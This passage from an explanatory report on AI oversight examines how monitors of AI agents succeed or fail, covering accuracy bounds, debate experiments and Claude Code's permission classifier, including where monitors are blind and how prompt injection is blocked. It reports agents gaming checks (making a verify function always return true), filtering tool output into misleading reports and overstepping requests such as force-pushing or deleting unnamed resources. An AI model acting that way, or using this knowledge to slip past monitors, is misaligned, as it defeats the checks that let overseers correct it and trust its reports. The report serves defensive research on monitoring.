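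In that experiment, the monitor had the whole task description and lacked only a candid account of the agent's plan. If the monitor hasn't read a runbook, more candid reasoning from the agent wouldn't make up for that, as with the spec.

### What the monitors scored

Xu tested nine language models as monitors, ranging from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. In one version of the test, monitors received only the exchange. In a second, they also received a real second run, in which the service answered the same request after the other customer's data was changed. A third version supplied the user's true stored value.

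In each version, Xu ran the monitors with and without a rule for what to compare. Under the rule, monitors that had two runs were to block the exchange if the assistant's stated value differed between them and approve it if it did not. Monitors that had only one run had to imagine the second and apply the same rule.

| The monitor has | Balanced accuracy without a rule | Balanced accuracy with a rule |
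| --- | --- | --- |
| The exchange only | 50.5% | 50.4%, with an imagined second run |
| The exchange and a real second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The exchange and the true stored value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining a second run doesn't remove the limit, because the monitor has to make that run up from the same transcript. Across seven models, the imagined value matched the one from the real second run 1.2% of the time, while picking one of the four values at random would have matched 25% of the time. In 62% of cases the monitor repeated the value it had already seen, and then nearly always approved the exchange, as the rule required. When it invented a different value, the rule required it to block the exchange, but it did so only 15% of the time. Xu considers it sensible to distrust evidence one has just made up. But when the monitors were given the option to answer that they couldn't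 verify the case, they used it only 12.6% of the time.

A real second run adds information because the service carries it out. If the other customer's data changes and the stated value changes with it, the answer must have depended on that data. The 90.0% is an average over models whose scores ranged from 70% to 100%.

The rule's effect is clearest when the monitor has the stored value. Having that value raises the limit to 100%, because the monitor only has to check whether two values are the same. Yet without the rule, the six models averaged 68.2%, and one scored 49%. With the rule, all six got every case right.

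The information a monitor has limits the score it can reach, and the procedure it follows affects how close it comes to that limit. A monitor that sees only the exchange has nothing to compare, so even a perfect rule doesn't help. If it also sees the stored value but has no rule, it often fails to use that value. For db-7, attaching the runbook to the monitor's input may therefore not be enough. The developer may also have to tell the monitor to find the entry for db-7 and check that it supports the agent's claim.

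### Knowing what to compare

Xu also tested monitors on leaks that were visible in the transcript. In these cases, the other customer's value came from the wrong kind of record, so the assistant might give "O+" as a delivery address. TV was 1, and a 20-line program that knew the possible values for each detail caught every leak with no false alarms. The nine language models averaged 60.9%.

The models could almost certainly tell a blood type from an address. When Xu added an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind, the average score of the seven models given both tests rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. On the cases with a TV of 0, they stayed at chance even with the instruction. Xu found no sign that more capable models did better on the visible leaks, although nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

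A monitor can also have the text it needs but not know what the text means. In another version of the experiment, Xu chose one of the four normal values, and leaks showed that value. Anyone who knew the choice could have caught every leak, but the language models didn't know it and averaged 49.8%. Similarly, a monitor could have a runbook in which staff mark retired databases in grey, but still need someone to tell it what grey means.

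To keep these cases apart, Xu splits a monitor's distance from a perfect score into three parts:

1 − balanced accuracy = (½ − TV/2) + ½(TV − TVₕ) + (½ + TVₕ/2 − balanced accuracy)

Here TVₕ is the largest difference between good and bad runs that a monitor with given knowledge could recognise. The first term is information missing from the text, the second is knowledge the monitor would need to interpret the text, and the third is information the monitor could have used but didn't. When the leaked value was an obvious mismatch, the whole loss was in the third term. When only Xu knew which value revealed the leak, the whole loss was in the second.

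The rule can be too narrow or too broad. In another test, the assistant sometimes leaked another customer's data in a passing remark instead of in the detail the user had requested. Monitors that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7% of the leaks in that detail but only 1.4% of those in the remark. When Xu told the monitors to block on any difference between the two runs, they caught 90.4% of the leaks in the remark but also blocked 75.7% of clean exchanges, because the assistant words its answers differently each time. Similarly, a monitor that checks only whether the runbook lists db-7 as retired could miss a note further down the page that says to keep it until the auditors have finished.

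More runs can help if the monitor knows what to compare. When each run used another customer's value drawn at random from the four, two runs showed the same value a quarter of the time despite the leak. This limits balanced accuracy to 87.5% with two runs and 99.2% with four. Monitors that compared only the stated value came within about one percentage point of these limits. If a leak only slightly changes how often an answer appears, the monitor needs many more runs. Xu shows that the number grows as 1/ε², where ε is the size of the change, so detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many runs.

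### What carries over to an agent's reasoning

The bound applies whether the monitor reads reasoning, tool calls, tool results or any combination of them. It also holds for honest agents. If an honest agent writes exactly the same reasoning whether or not it has read the runbook correctly, TV is 0 for a monitor that reads only the reasoning.

Complete identity of this kind is probably rare. An agent that misread a page may sound less certain, quote less of it or skip a check, and any such difference raises TV above 0. Developers could try to increase these differences, for example by having agents copy out the line they rely on and the date of the page's last edit. A misreading would then often be visible in the reasoning. But a copied line only helps if it is accurate, and a monitor without the page can't confirm that.

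Nobody knows TV for real agents. Xu could calculate it because a program generated the test cases, but a developer would have to estimate it from many runs already labelled safe or harmful. The bound can therefore explain why a monitor fails, but it can't by itself predict how often one will fail on a company's database deletions.

The measured scores carry over much less well than the bound. The main experiment used two-line exchanges with no chain of thought, and it covered 40 kinds of detail with four values each. Xu did find the same general pattern in longer synthetic transcripts and in output from a server with a real caching bug. But checking whether two blood types are the same is also far easier than working out whether a page of instructions permits a deletion.

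The monitors were old by late 2026, and Xu limited their answers to 40 tokens when they had to give only a verdict, which left almost no room for written reasoning. A current model that can reason before it answers might well work out that it should compare the stated value with the stored one. It would then score far above 68.2% without a rule. If it saw only the exchange, it still couldn't score above 50% on average.

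Even the older models responded differently in Xu's second experiment, where the monitor had to decide whether an assistant was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with whatever opinion the user had expressed. The second run reversed the user's opinion. With both runs and a rule, monitors averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o fell from 99% without the rule to 89% with it. Developers would need to test a rule again for each new kind of misbehaviour, even if it had worked for another.

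A monitor that has to exercise judgement may need more than information and a rule. The jury that reviewed security analyses for Li and colleagues included GPT-5.4, a newer model than any in Xu's experiment. Even with a reference answer, the jury assigned the right label (correct, partly correct or incorrect) to only 42% of one model's analyses. Labelling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Li and colleagues then tried a stricter rule that made jurors quote code as evidence for each condition that a vulnerability requires. The jury accepted fewer bad analyses under this rule, but it labelled almost none as correct. A human expert with the same material agreed moderately well with the original human labels, so the material contained much of what a reviewer needed.

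## Judges who had to rely on arguments about a text they could not read

The monitors in Xu's experiment only had to compare two short values. Reasoning about a document is harder to judge because the monitor has to decide whether a passage it hasn't read supports a conclusion. The closest controlled evidence comes from reading-comprehension experiments, in which a judge answers a question about a hidden story with help from advisers who have read it.

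Researchers designed these experiments to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, rather than to test chain-of-thought monitoring. They hid the story from the judges to create a gap in knowledge. They acknowledge that future systems may also reason better than their supervisors, which hiding a story doesn't test. But a monitor that hasn't read the runbook is in a similar position to the judges, because it is also missing text that the AI has read.

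### The hidden story

Most of the experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The researchers picked questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 6,000 to 7,000 tokens, so that judges could rarely answer from general knowledge. They kept two options for each question, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate between two copies of a language model about why a family in a story is travelling together. The judge hadn't read the story. One copy argued that the family were missionaries who wanted to colonise new planets, and quoted a character who expects to build "a good-sized community". The other argued that they were travelling to make money, and quoted the grandfather on his hundred million dollars. Neither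 copy disputed that the other's quotation was real, but they disagreed about what the quotations meant, and the judge had to choose between them.

The experiments compare up to four conditions, in which the judge gets no help, one adviser (consultancy), two advisers who argue for opposite answers (debate), or the full text. In consultancy, researchers usually tell the adviser which answer to defend, and assign the wrong one half the time. The judge's accuracy then equals its balanced accuracy, so a judge who always agreed with the adviser would score 50%.

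### One adviser, two advisers and the full text

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team, as judges and advisers. In some sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human advisers. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the adviser. It wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a second copy that hadn't read the story picked the most persuasive. The judges were 21 trained people and several language models, the best of which was GPT-4-Turbo.

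| Judge and adviser | Size of test | No help | One adviser | Two opposed advisers | Full text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People advised by people (Michael and colleagues) | 250 sessions | About 50% | 74% | 84% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| People advised by GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 163 sessions | About 50% | 80% | 78% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| People advised by GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 47 questions | 60%, on 24 other questions | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |
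| GPT-4-Turbo advised by GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 47 questions | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The last row is the most relevant to automated monitoring. A single adviser raised the language model's score by 6 points, while the full text would have raised it by more than 44. People did much better with the same kind of help. The models are old, but Khan and colleagues found the same advantage for two advisers over one on a larger set of 400 questions, with every language model they tried as a judge.

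Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the test to judges weaker than their advisers. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the adviser and four language models were the judges. They were tested on 128 questions from each of three datasets, each question based on an article hidden from the judges. All four judges did best when they could read the full article. Three of them did better with two opposing advisers than with one or none, but the weakest, Gemma 7B, did no better with two than with none.

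The second adviser could help in two ways, by pointing out flaws in the first one's argument or by showing the judge other parts of the text. Arnesen and colleagues separated these effects on 433 questions. Their judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts, was right 68% of the time with one adviser. When the judge read each of two advisers' arguments separately and they averaged its verdicts, accuracy rose to 72%. It reached 75% when the judge read both arguments together, although neither adviser had seen the other's. Letting the advisers reply to each other added only two more points. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing the evidence for both answers.

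Later work on debate has mostly moved away from hidden texts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 study of claims about COVID-19, again found that human judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for automated judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies judges who can see the whole problem and need help only in assessing the answer. Kenton and colleagues had found mixed results in that setting when they compared debate with no help, but debate helped more reliably when the advisers could supply text that the judge lacked.

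In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured the effect of a missing source more directly, without advisers. They had three language models check claims with and without the document each claim was about. Balanced accuracy was 56.5–58.7% without the document and 77.5–79.5% with it. The models included the cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.8, but the worst judge with the document beat the best judge without it by nearly 19 points.

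### What a genuine quotation proves

The advisers in the story experiments could prove that a line was really in the text, which an agent's reasoning usually can't do. In Khan and colleagues' version, the adviser put quotation tags around the words it quoted. A program removed the punctuation and capital letters from both the quotation and the story, then searched the story for an exact match. It marked the quotation as verified if it found one and unverified otherwise. The researchers told the judges to trust only verified quotations.

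The quotation check helped judges more than the arguments did. GPT-4-Turbo judged less accurately when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, because an adviser defending the wrong answer could make things up. Its accuracy was higher with the quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. Of the human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

If both quotations in the debate about the travelling family are genuine, then a quotation that passes the check supports the wrong answer. The program can confirm that a character hopes to build a community, but not that this is why the family set out, or that the rest of the story is consistent with this. *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) describes a system for detecting scam videos in which a program confirms that each quotation is a continuous excerpt of the source, and a judge then decides whether the source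 justifies the conclusion. That judge can consult the original video, whereas the judges in the story experiments saw only what the advisers had selected.

Khan and colleagues reviewed the human judges' mistakes and found that in 74% of those made with one adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser defending the wrong answer. These advisers often quoted lines that seemed to support their case and avoided lines that would have refuted it. The judge could ask for contrary evidence, but if none appeared, the judge couldn't tell whether the story contained none or the adviser was withholding it.

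In Michael and colleagues' sessions between people, judges did worse with a lone adviser than with two opposed advisers, even though the lone adviser quoted more new text per round (about 402 characters, compared with 362 for the two together). Lone advisers who defended wrong answers deceived the judges 40% of the time. On average, judges in these sessions saw less than 6% of the story.

A system can't support a claim about what a text leaves out by quoting the text. Kumar and colleagues describe a system that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then told the user that the passages didn't give enough information to determine the cost. But one passage gave a price range per square foot. A judge who saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts, but flagged it after receiving the passages. An agent that writes "the runbook doesn't mention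 any restrictions on db-7" makes the same kind of claim.

### How far reasoning resembles a lone adviser

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge with one adviser. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning but not its files is in that position too. The agent chooses which parts of the files to mention, and nobody with access to the same files argues against it.

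The resemblance is imperfect, partly because a working agent isn't wrong half the time. Kenton and colleagues came closer to real use by looking only at sessions in which the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was correct for 88% of the questions with a hidden article, but the judges found the adviser about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. A judge who always agreed with this adviser would be right 88% of the time but catch none of its errors, so the judge's balanced accuracy would be 50%. A developer who tracks only a monitor's overall accuracy could easily miss this failure to catch errors.

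A more important difference is that advisers write to persuade, whereas an agent writes its reasoning to work out what to do. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. let their advisers reason in private and showed the judge only the finished argument. Their results are therefore about persuasion, and are only indirect evidence of how well a judge would do with the reasoning itself.

There are good reasons to expect the reasoning to be more useful than an adviser's arguments. Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as a lone adviser became more persuasive, so a text that nobody has optimised for persuasion should mislead them less. Reasoning can also include evidence against its own conclusion, which an adviser who wanted to win would probably leave out. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) gives the example of a model that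 was asked when Toyota first came to the United States and answered 1958, although the reference answer was 1957. Its reasoning included the possibility that some sources might give 1957 for the first imports.

Tu and colleagues tested whether judges benefit from such reasoning. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, 500 factual questions, and it answered 23.2% correctly. Ten language models, including Qwen3-8B itself, then judged each answer, first without and then with the reasoning that had led to it. The judges had no source to consult but could use their general knowledge. The table shows some of the results, converted to balanced accuracy.

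| Judge | Wrong answers rejected, without and with the reasoning | Right answers accepted, without and with the reasoning | Balanced accuracy, without and with the reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71%, 92% | 91%, 56% | 81%, 74% |
| GPT-4o | 70%, 71% | 89%, 83% | 79%, 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55%, 77% | 91%, 75% | 73%, 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50%, 14% | 84%, 96% | 67%, 55% |

Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can partly use reasoning as evidence. When Claude had the reasoning, it rejected far more wrong answers, but it also rejected nearly half of the right ones, so it had mostly become stricter. Qwen3-8B accepted answers much more often. Only DeepSeek's balanced accuracy improved, by about three points. Every judge, including Claude, became more likely to accept wrong answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model than Qwen3-8B.

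Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, compared the effects of reasoning and persuasion on 14 models. Each model saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when they had no explanation, 28.6% when the answer came with step-by-step reasoning, and 29.9% when it came with an argument written to persuade. They also accepted more right answers when they had an explanation. The explanations made the models more likely to agree, even though they could have checked the image, but didn't clearly change their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Newer models may resist this better. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected slightly more wrong answers when they had the reasoning, although Luna was misled on a second set of questions.

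People have a similar weakness. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agreed with a model's answer were less likely to notice errors in the reasoning behind it.

An honest mistake may also be harder to detect than a lie. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued alone for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued alone for the right one. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 argued so badly for wrong answers that judges could tell they were wrong. An agent that has misread a runbook is not trying to deceive, so its reasoning may not show the same weakness.

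An agent's reasoning is likely to help a monitor more than a persuasive argument would if the agent noticed a problem and wrote it down, as with the year 1957. If the agent overlooked the problem, it probably won't help much that the reasoning wasn't written to persuade. For example, an agent that skims past the words "once billing has moved" will express no doubt about them in its reasoning, so the monitor would need someone else to quote them.

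### Quoted lines in the db-7 case

An obvious remedy is to make agents quote the lines they rely on and have software confirm the quotations. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a protocol of this kind, in which an agent labels each important claim by type. If the claim is a citation, a program compares it with the recorded source without using a language model.

Suppose the company that owns db-7 requires the agent to quote the runbook entry that permits a deletion before it deletes a database. A program then searches for the quotation in the tool results from that session. The monitor reads the agent's reasoning and the quotation, but not the rest of the page.

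| What happened | Result of the check | Can the monitor catch the error? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The entry lists db-7 as retired and is up to date | Passes | There is no error |
| The agent never opened the runbook and guessed | Fails | Yes |
| The entry reads "db-7: retire once billing has moved", and the agent quotes all of it | Passes | Yes, if it notices the condition |
| The same entry, but the agent quotes only "db-7: retire" | Passes | No |
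| The entry lists db-7 as retired but is out of date | Passes | No |

The rule works well against guesses. The program searches the session's tool results, not the live runbook, so even a correct guess fails if the agent never opened the page. The rule may also prevent some misreadings, because copying out the whole entry gives the agent another chance to notice the condition.

The main weakness of this check is that the agent decides where the quotation starts and ends. A developer can partly fix this by requiring the agent to quote the complete entry rather than a phrase from it. The program should also compare punctuation. The one that Khan and colleagues used ignored it, so it would have accepted "db-7: retired" as a match even if an engineer had written "db-7: retired?" as a question for colleagues.

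Quoting an entry in full can still leave out important context from elsewhere on the page. The agent could quote the entry that lists db-7 as retired without having read the note further down about waiting for the auditors. To catch this, the program could collect the relevant lines itself and pass them to the monitor. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the 11% of a source most relevant to the claims under review could still find 98% of the errors detectable with the whole source. A simple search for "db-7" would find the note about the auditors, but it would miss a general rule such as "no deletions in the last week of the quarter".

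Quotations from tool results can mislead in the same way. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a linter, a program that looks for likely mistakes in code, and filtered its output down to the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms." The line would pass any authenticity check, but it shows only how many files the linter read and how long that took, not how many problems it found.

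Sometimes a tool's output leaves out a relevant fact. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) tested 40 pairs of tool outputs that differed in whether they disclosed such a fact. In one example, an archive search reported finding 20 documents from 1920, but a reader couldn't tell whether the archive held only 20 or the search had stopped at 20. Agents overclaimed much less when the output disclosed the missing fact, and in most cases models checking the agents' answers reversed their verdicts. A program that confirms quotations would have approved a quotation from either version.

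Claims that something is missing need a different check. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that searches all of an agent's recorded tool calls to test whether the agent skipped a step, rather than accepting the agent's statement as proof. A similar search could show that the agent never asked which programs were connected to db-7, but not whether any were connected.

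The company could also have another model with access to the runbook act as the second adviser and look for the strongest line against deleting db-7. The monitor would read that line next to the agent's quotation. Arnesen and colleagues' results suggest that the two models wouldn't need to argue with each other, because most of the benefit comes from seeing both sides' evidence. But the second model would have to be good at finding that line. In 67% of the mistakes that Khan and colleagues' human judges made after a debate, the adviser defending the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly.

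The monitor would then have to recognise that a true line can give a false impression. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave language models evidence about a claim and asked them to choose a verdict. One verdict was for claims that are literally true but omit important context, and the models chose it less often than they should have.

If the company can show the monitor the whole runbook page, it should do that instead. Even the weakest judges in Kenton and colleagues' experiment did better with the article than with any combination of advisers. Quotation is more useful when the page is confidential or very long, because a program can check the quotation against the page without showing the page to the monitor. Either way, the monitor learns only what the runbook says about db-7. If the entry is out of date, somebody still has to look at the database.

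## Claude Code's permission classifier, which never sees tool results

Showing a monitor the agent's files is the obvious fix if it makes mistakes because it hasn't read them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, decided against this for the monitor in Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude Code runs commands and edits files on the user's behalf, and it used to ask permission before most of these actions. Users approved 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and over time many stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

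The classifier reads neither the agent's reasoning nor tool results, and Anthropic describes it as a complement to chain-of-thought monitoring. If an agent plans to steal data but keeps the plan out of its reasoning, the classifier can still flag the attempt to upload the data. A chain-of-thought monitor is more useful when the action looks harmless but the reasoning doesn't. For example, the agent that planned to "fudge" its task by making `verify` always return true would only have had to edit a file in its own project, and auto mode allows most such edits without review.

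### One deletion, from request to verdict

Suppose the company that owns db-7 uses auto mode, and an employee writes "Cut our storage costs." The agent opens the runbook. Claude Code allows this without consulting the classifier, because reading a file changes nothing. The agent then adds a list of unused databases to a notes file in the project. Claude Code allows that too, because the user can review and undo changes to project files.

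Next, the agent issues a command to delete db-7. Any rules that the user has written to allow or forbid particular commands take effect first. If none of them matches, the command goes to the classifier, which has two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the filter doesn't object, the command runs. If it does, the second stage gets the same material and an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. (This reasoning is the classifier's own, and has nothing to do with the agent's.)

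The second stage compares the command with a list of things to block, looks for exceptions, and then looks for evidence that the user asked for the action. One of the default blocks in Anthropic's current documentation covers deleting a resource, such as a database, that Claude didn't create during the session and the user didn't name. "Cut our storage costs" doesn't name db-7, so the classifier should block the deletion. The agent then learns which rule it broke and can look for a safer way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code normally goes back to asking the user for permission.

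The classifier bases its verdict on the user's messages, the agent's tool calls, and CLAUDE.md, a file in which users keep standing instructions for the agent. Claude Code now also leaves out tool calls that only look something up, such as opening or searching a file. The classifier therefore can't tell whether the agent ever opened the runbook, which a monitor with all the tool calls could. (Anthropic's description covers the checks that Claude Code itself requests. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now carry out the checks instead.)

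If the rest of the session is the same, the classifier gets identical material whether the runbook is correct, outdated, misread or unopened.

### Why Anthropic withholds the reasoning and the tool results

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved an action. The experiment by Cai and colleagues gives some support to this worry, because explanations led models to accept more wrong answers. Anthropic is mainly concerned with overeager agents, which try to help but go further than the user would approve, and which may believe their own justifications.

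Tool results raise a different problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent in a web page or file. Anthropic gives the example of a file containing an instruction to send .env, which often holds passwords and keys, to an outside address. If the agent follows the instruction, the classifier can block the command based on the command alone, because it would send secrets somewhere the user never mentioned. The planted text can't influence the classifier directly, because the classifier's input excludes tool results.

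The agent still reads tool results, so a separate check scans them first and attaches a warning to anything suspicious. An attacker has to get past this scan and then get the agent to issue a command that the classifier rates as safe and authorised.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it do worse on a set of real overeager actions. Anthropic thinks this is because a shorter record is easier to read and less likely to let the agent's framing influence the classifier. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

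This evidence is useful but limited. Anthropic gives no figures for the comparison and doesn't separate the effect of the agent's messages from that of the tool results, so it isn't clear whether tool results alone would have done any harm. The test also consisted only of overeager actions, where the main question is what the user had allowed. If the agent had misread documents instead, the tool results might well have helped. OpenAI chose the opposite design for its internal coding agents, whose monitor gets the full record.

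### What the classifier gets wrong

Anthropic measured false alarms on real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on two sets of dangerous actions, one real and one consisting of synthetic attempts to exfiltrate private data.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 real tool calls: harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions: dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
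| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts: dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode usable by cutting the number of harmless calls blocked from roughly 850 in every 10,000 to about 40. But it only reviews actions the first stage flagged, so it can't catch anything the first stage missed. On both sets, it also released enough dangerous actions to more than double the misses.

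The 17% comes to about nine of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now uses Sonnet 5 by default.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. In one example, the user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request, a set of proposed changes to some code. The agent then tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code and went beyond what the user had asked for. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated this as approval for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

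Seeing tool results would probably not have prevented these misses, because the classifier had the user's words and read too much into them. The misses resemble the jury's mistake about null characters more than the case of a monitor that lacks the runbook.

Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, which may partly explain why so many misses were of this kind. If an agent deleted a database because of an outdated runbook and nobody noticed, the deletion wouldn't be in the set.

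Outside researchers found much higher error rates when they deliberately made the limits of a request unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the classifier with 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. Among the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed, for a balanced accuracy of about 49%, no better than guessing. The miss rate rose to 81.0% when Ji and colleagues included actions that never reach the classifier. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the choice of cases and don't regard the two results as contradictory.

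### An identifier the user never mentioned

Anthropic concedes that withholding tool results has a drawback. If the agent acts on "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Anthropic accepts this in return for better protection against prompt injection.

One of its own incidents shows why the origin of a name matters. A user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computer cluster. The agent searched the cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though that job could have belonged to somebody else.

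When the agent issues a command to cancel job abc123, it may have found exactly one job belonging to the user, found several and picked the wrong one, or made the name up. The command is the same in each case, so the classifier has to treat all three alike. Under Anthropic's instructions, anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The classifier should therefore block all three, and the user has to confirm the cancellation even if the agent found the right job.

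A program could resolve part of this uncertainty without exposing the classifier to hostile text. It could search the earlier tool results for "abc123" and tell the classifier only whether the name appeared, much like the program that checked quotations for the judges. This would catch an invented name, but not the wrong name chosen from a real list.

Users can already give the classifier more context with a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs after a tool call. The hook can attach a note to the result, and the classifier receives the note but not the result. For example, a company could write a hook that looks up a job's owner and adds "abc123 belongs to the current user". The hook would have to avoid copying text from the result, because that text could pass hostile instructions to the classifier.

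### Permission can often be judged without the facts

A monitor may have to judge intent, factual premises and authorisation. Auto mode is best suited to judging authorisation, because its classifier reads the user's messages but not the tool results, which contain most of the facts.

Anthropic's rules use this to replace some questions of fact with questions of permission. The classifier doesn't need to know whether db-7 is retired if the rule is that the user has to name it. If the user sets a condition, such as "don't delete db-7 until billing has moved", the classifier should block the deletion until the user lifts the restriction. The agent's own conclusion that billing has moved isn't enough, so the rule causes an interruption even when the agent is right.

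The user now has to answer the question of fact. An employee who runs the billing system may know the answer. Another employee might ask the agent, be told that "the runbook lists db-7 as retired", and reply "Then delete db-7." This reply names the action and the database, so the classifier can let the deletion through even though nobody has checked the runbook.

Permission can also depend on a fact the classifier cannot check. "Delete db-7 if the runbook lists it as retired" names the database, but the classifier cannot tell whether the condition is met. The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so it can also lose a user's restriction if Claude Code shortens a long session and drops the message that contained it. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to write a rule that forbids the command outright.

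In other cases, the classifier can't tell what the command will do. `make clean` usually deletes files left over from building a program, but the steps are in a separate file called a Makefile. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which a user asks for this kind of clean-up. In one, the Makefile deletes only the leftover files, while in the other it deletes the source code and its history.

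The Makefile was already in the project, so its contents reach the agent only as a tool result, which the classifier never sees. If the agent had written the Makefile during the session, the classifier could have read its contents in the tool call.

Wu and colleagues tested auto mode on 102 tasks in which a tool that came with the project secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and the same command but a harmless tool. Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and 3.9% of the safe twins. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 50%, which is what Xu's bound predicts when the good and bad cases look the same. The researchers set the classifier to use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic's own model might block more or fewer commands, but it would have the same difficulty telling the twins apart.

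With the classifier, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. This fell to 6.9% when Wu and colleagues replaced the classifier with an approver that used the same model but also received a report of what the command had done in a trial run.

Their results also suggest that adding ordinary tool results wouldn't have been enough. In a separate comparison, an approver that read only the command let 44.1% of the dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked 52.0% of the safe twins. When it read the full dialogue, including shortened tool results, it let only 17.6% of the dangerous tasks end in harm but blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. The approver became more cautious without getting much better at telling which tools were dangerous.

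Anthropic warned of this kind of failure in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The company wrote that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or if Claude knew too little about the environment.

### Facts that Anthropic has added back

Since the launch, Anthropic has given the classifier a few selected facts about the environment. For example, some commands discard code changes that the user hasn't yet committed (recorded in the project's history). Before such a command runs, Claude Code itself checks for uncommitted changes and passes the result to the classifier. The result is a short answer to a question that Anthropic chose in advance, and the agent has no part in reporting it.

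When some other facts are missing, the classifier blocks the action until it can see them. For example, a delete command may use a variable in place of the files' location. If the classifier hasn't seen the agent set that variable, it can't determine what the command would delete, so it blocks the command until the agent writes out the location or the user names it.

There is some evidence that the extra context helps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, including the state of the code and whether a repository was public, but it also added rules on handling data. The share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had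 never seen, it caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The new rules may explain some of the improvement.

Even so, the result fits with the earlier finding that showing the classifier raw tool results and the agent's messages made it worse. A developer can withhold the raw text and still supply the one fact a decision depends on, if someone has identified that fact beforehand. Anthropic could do this for uncommitted changes because every programmer has them. It can't know in advance that one company records its databases' status in a runbook, so the company would have to write its own hook for db-7.

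Some gaps of this kind remain. According to Anthropic's guide to configuring auto mode, if the agent runs a command to find out whether a repository is public, the classifier receives the command but not its output. The user has to state whether the repository is public in a message or in the settings.

### When the agent passes work to another agent

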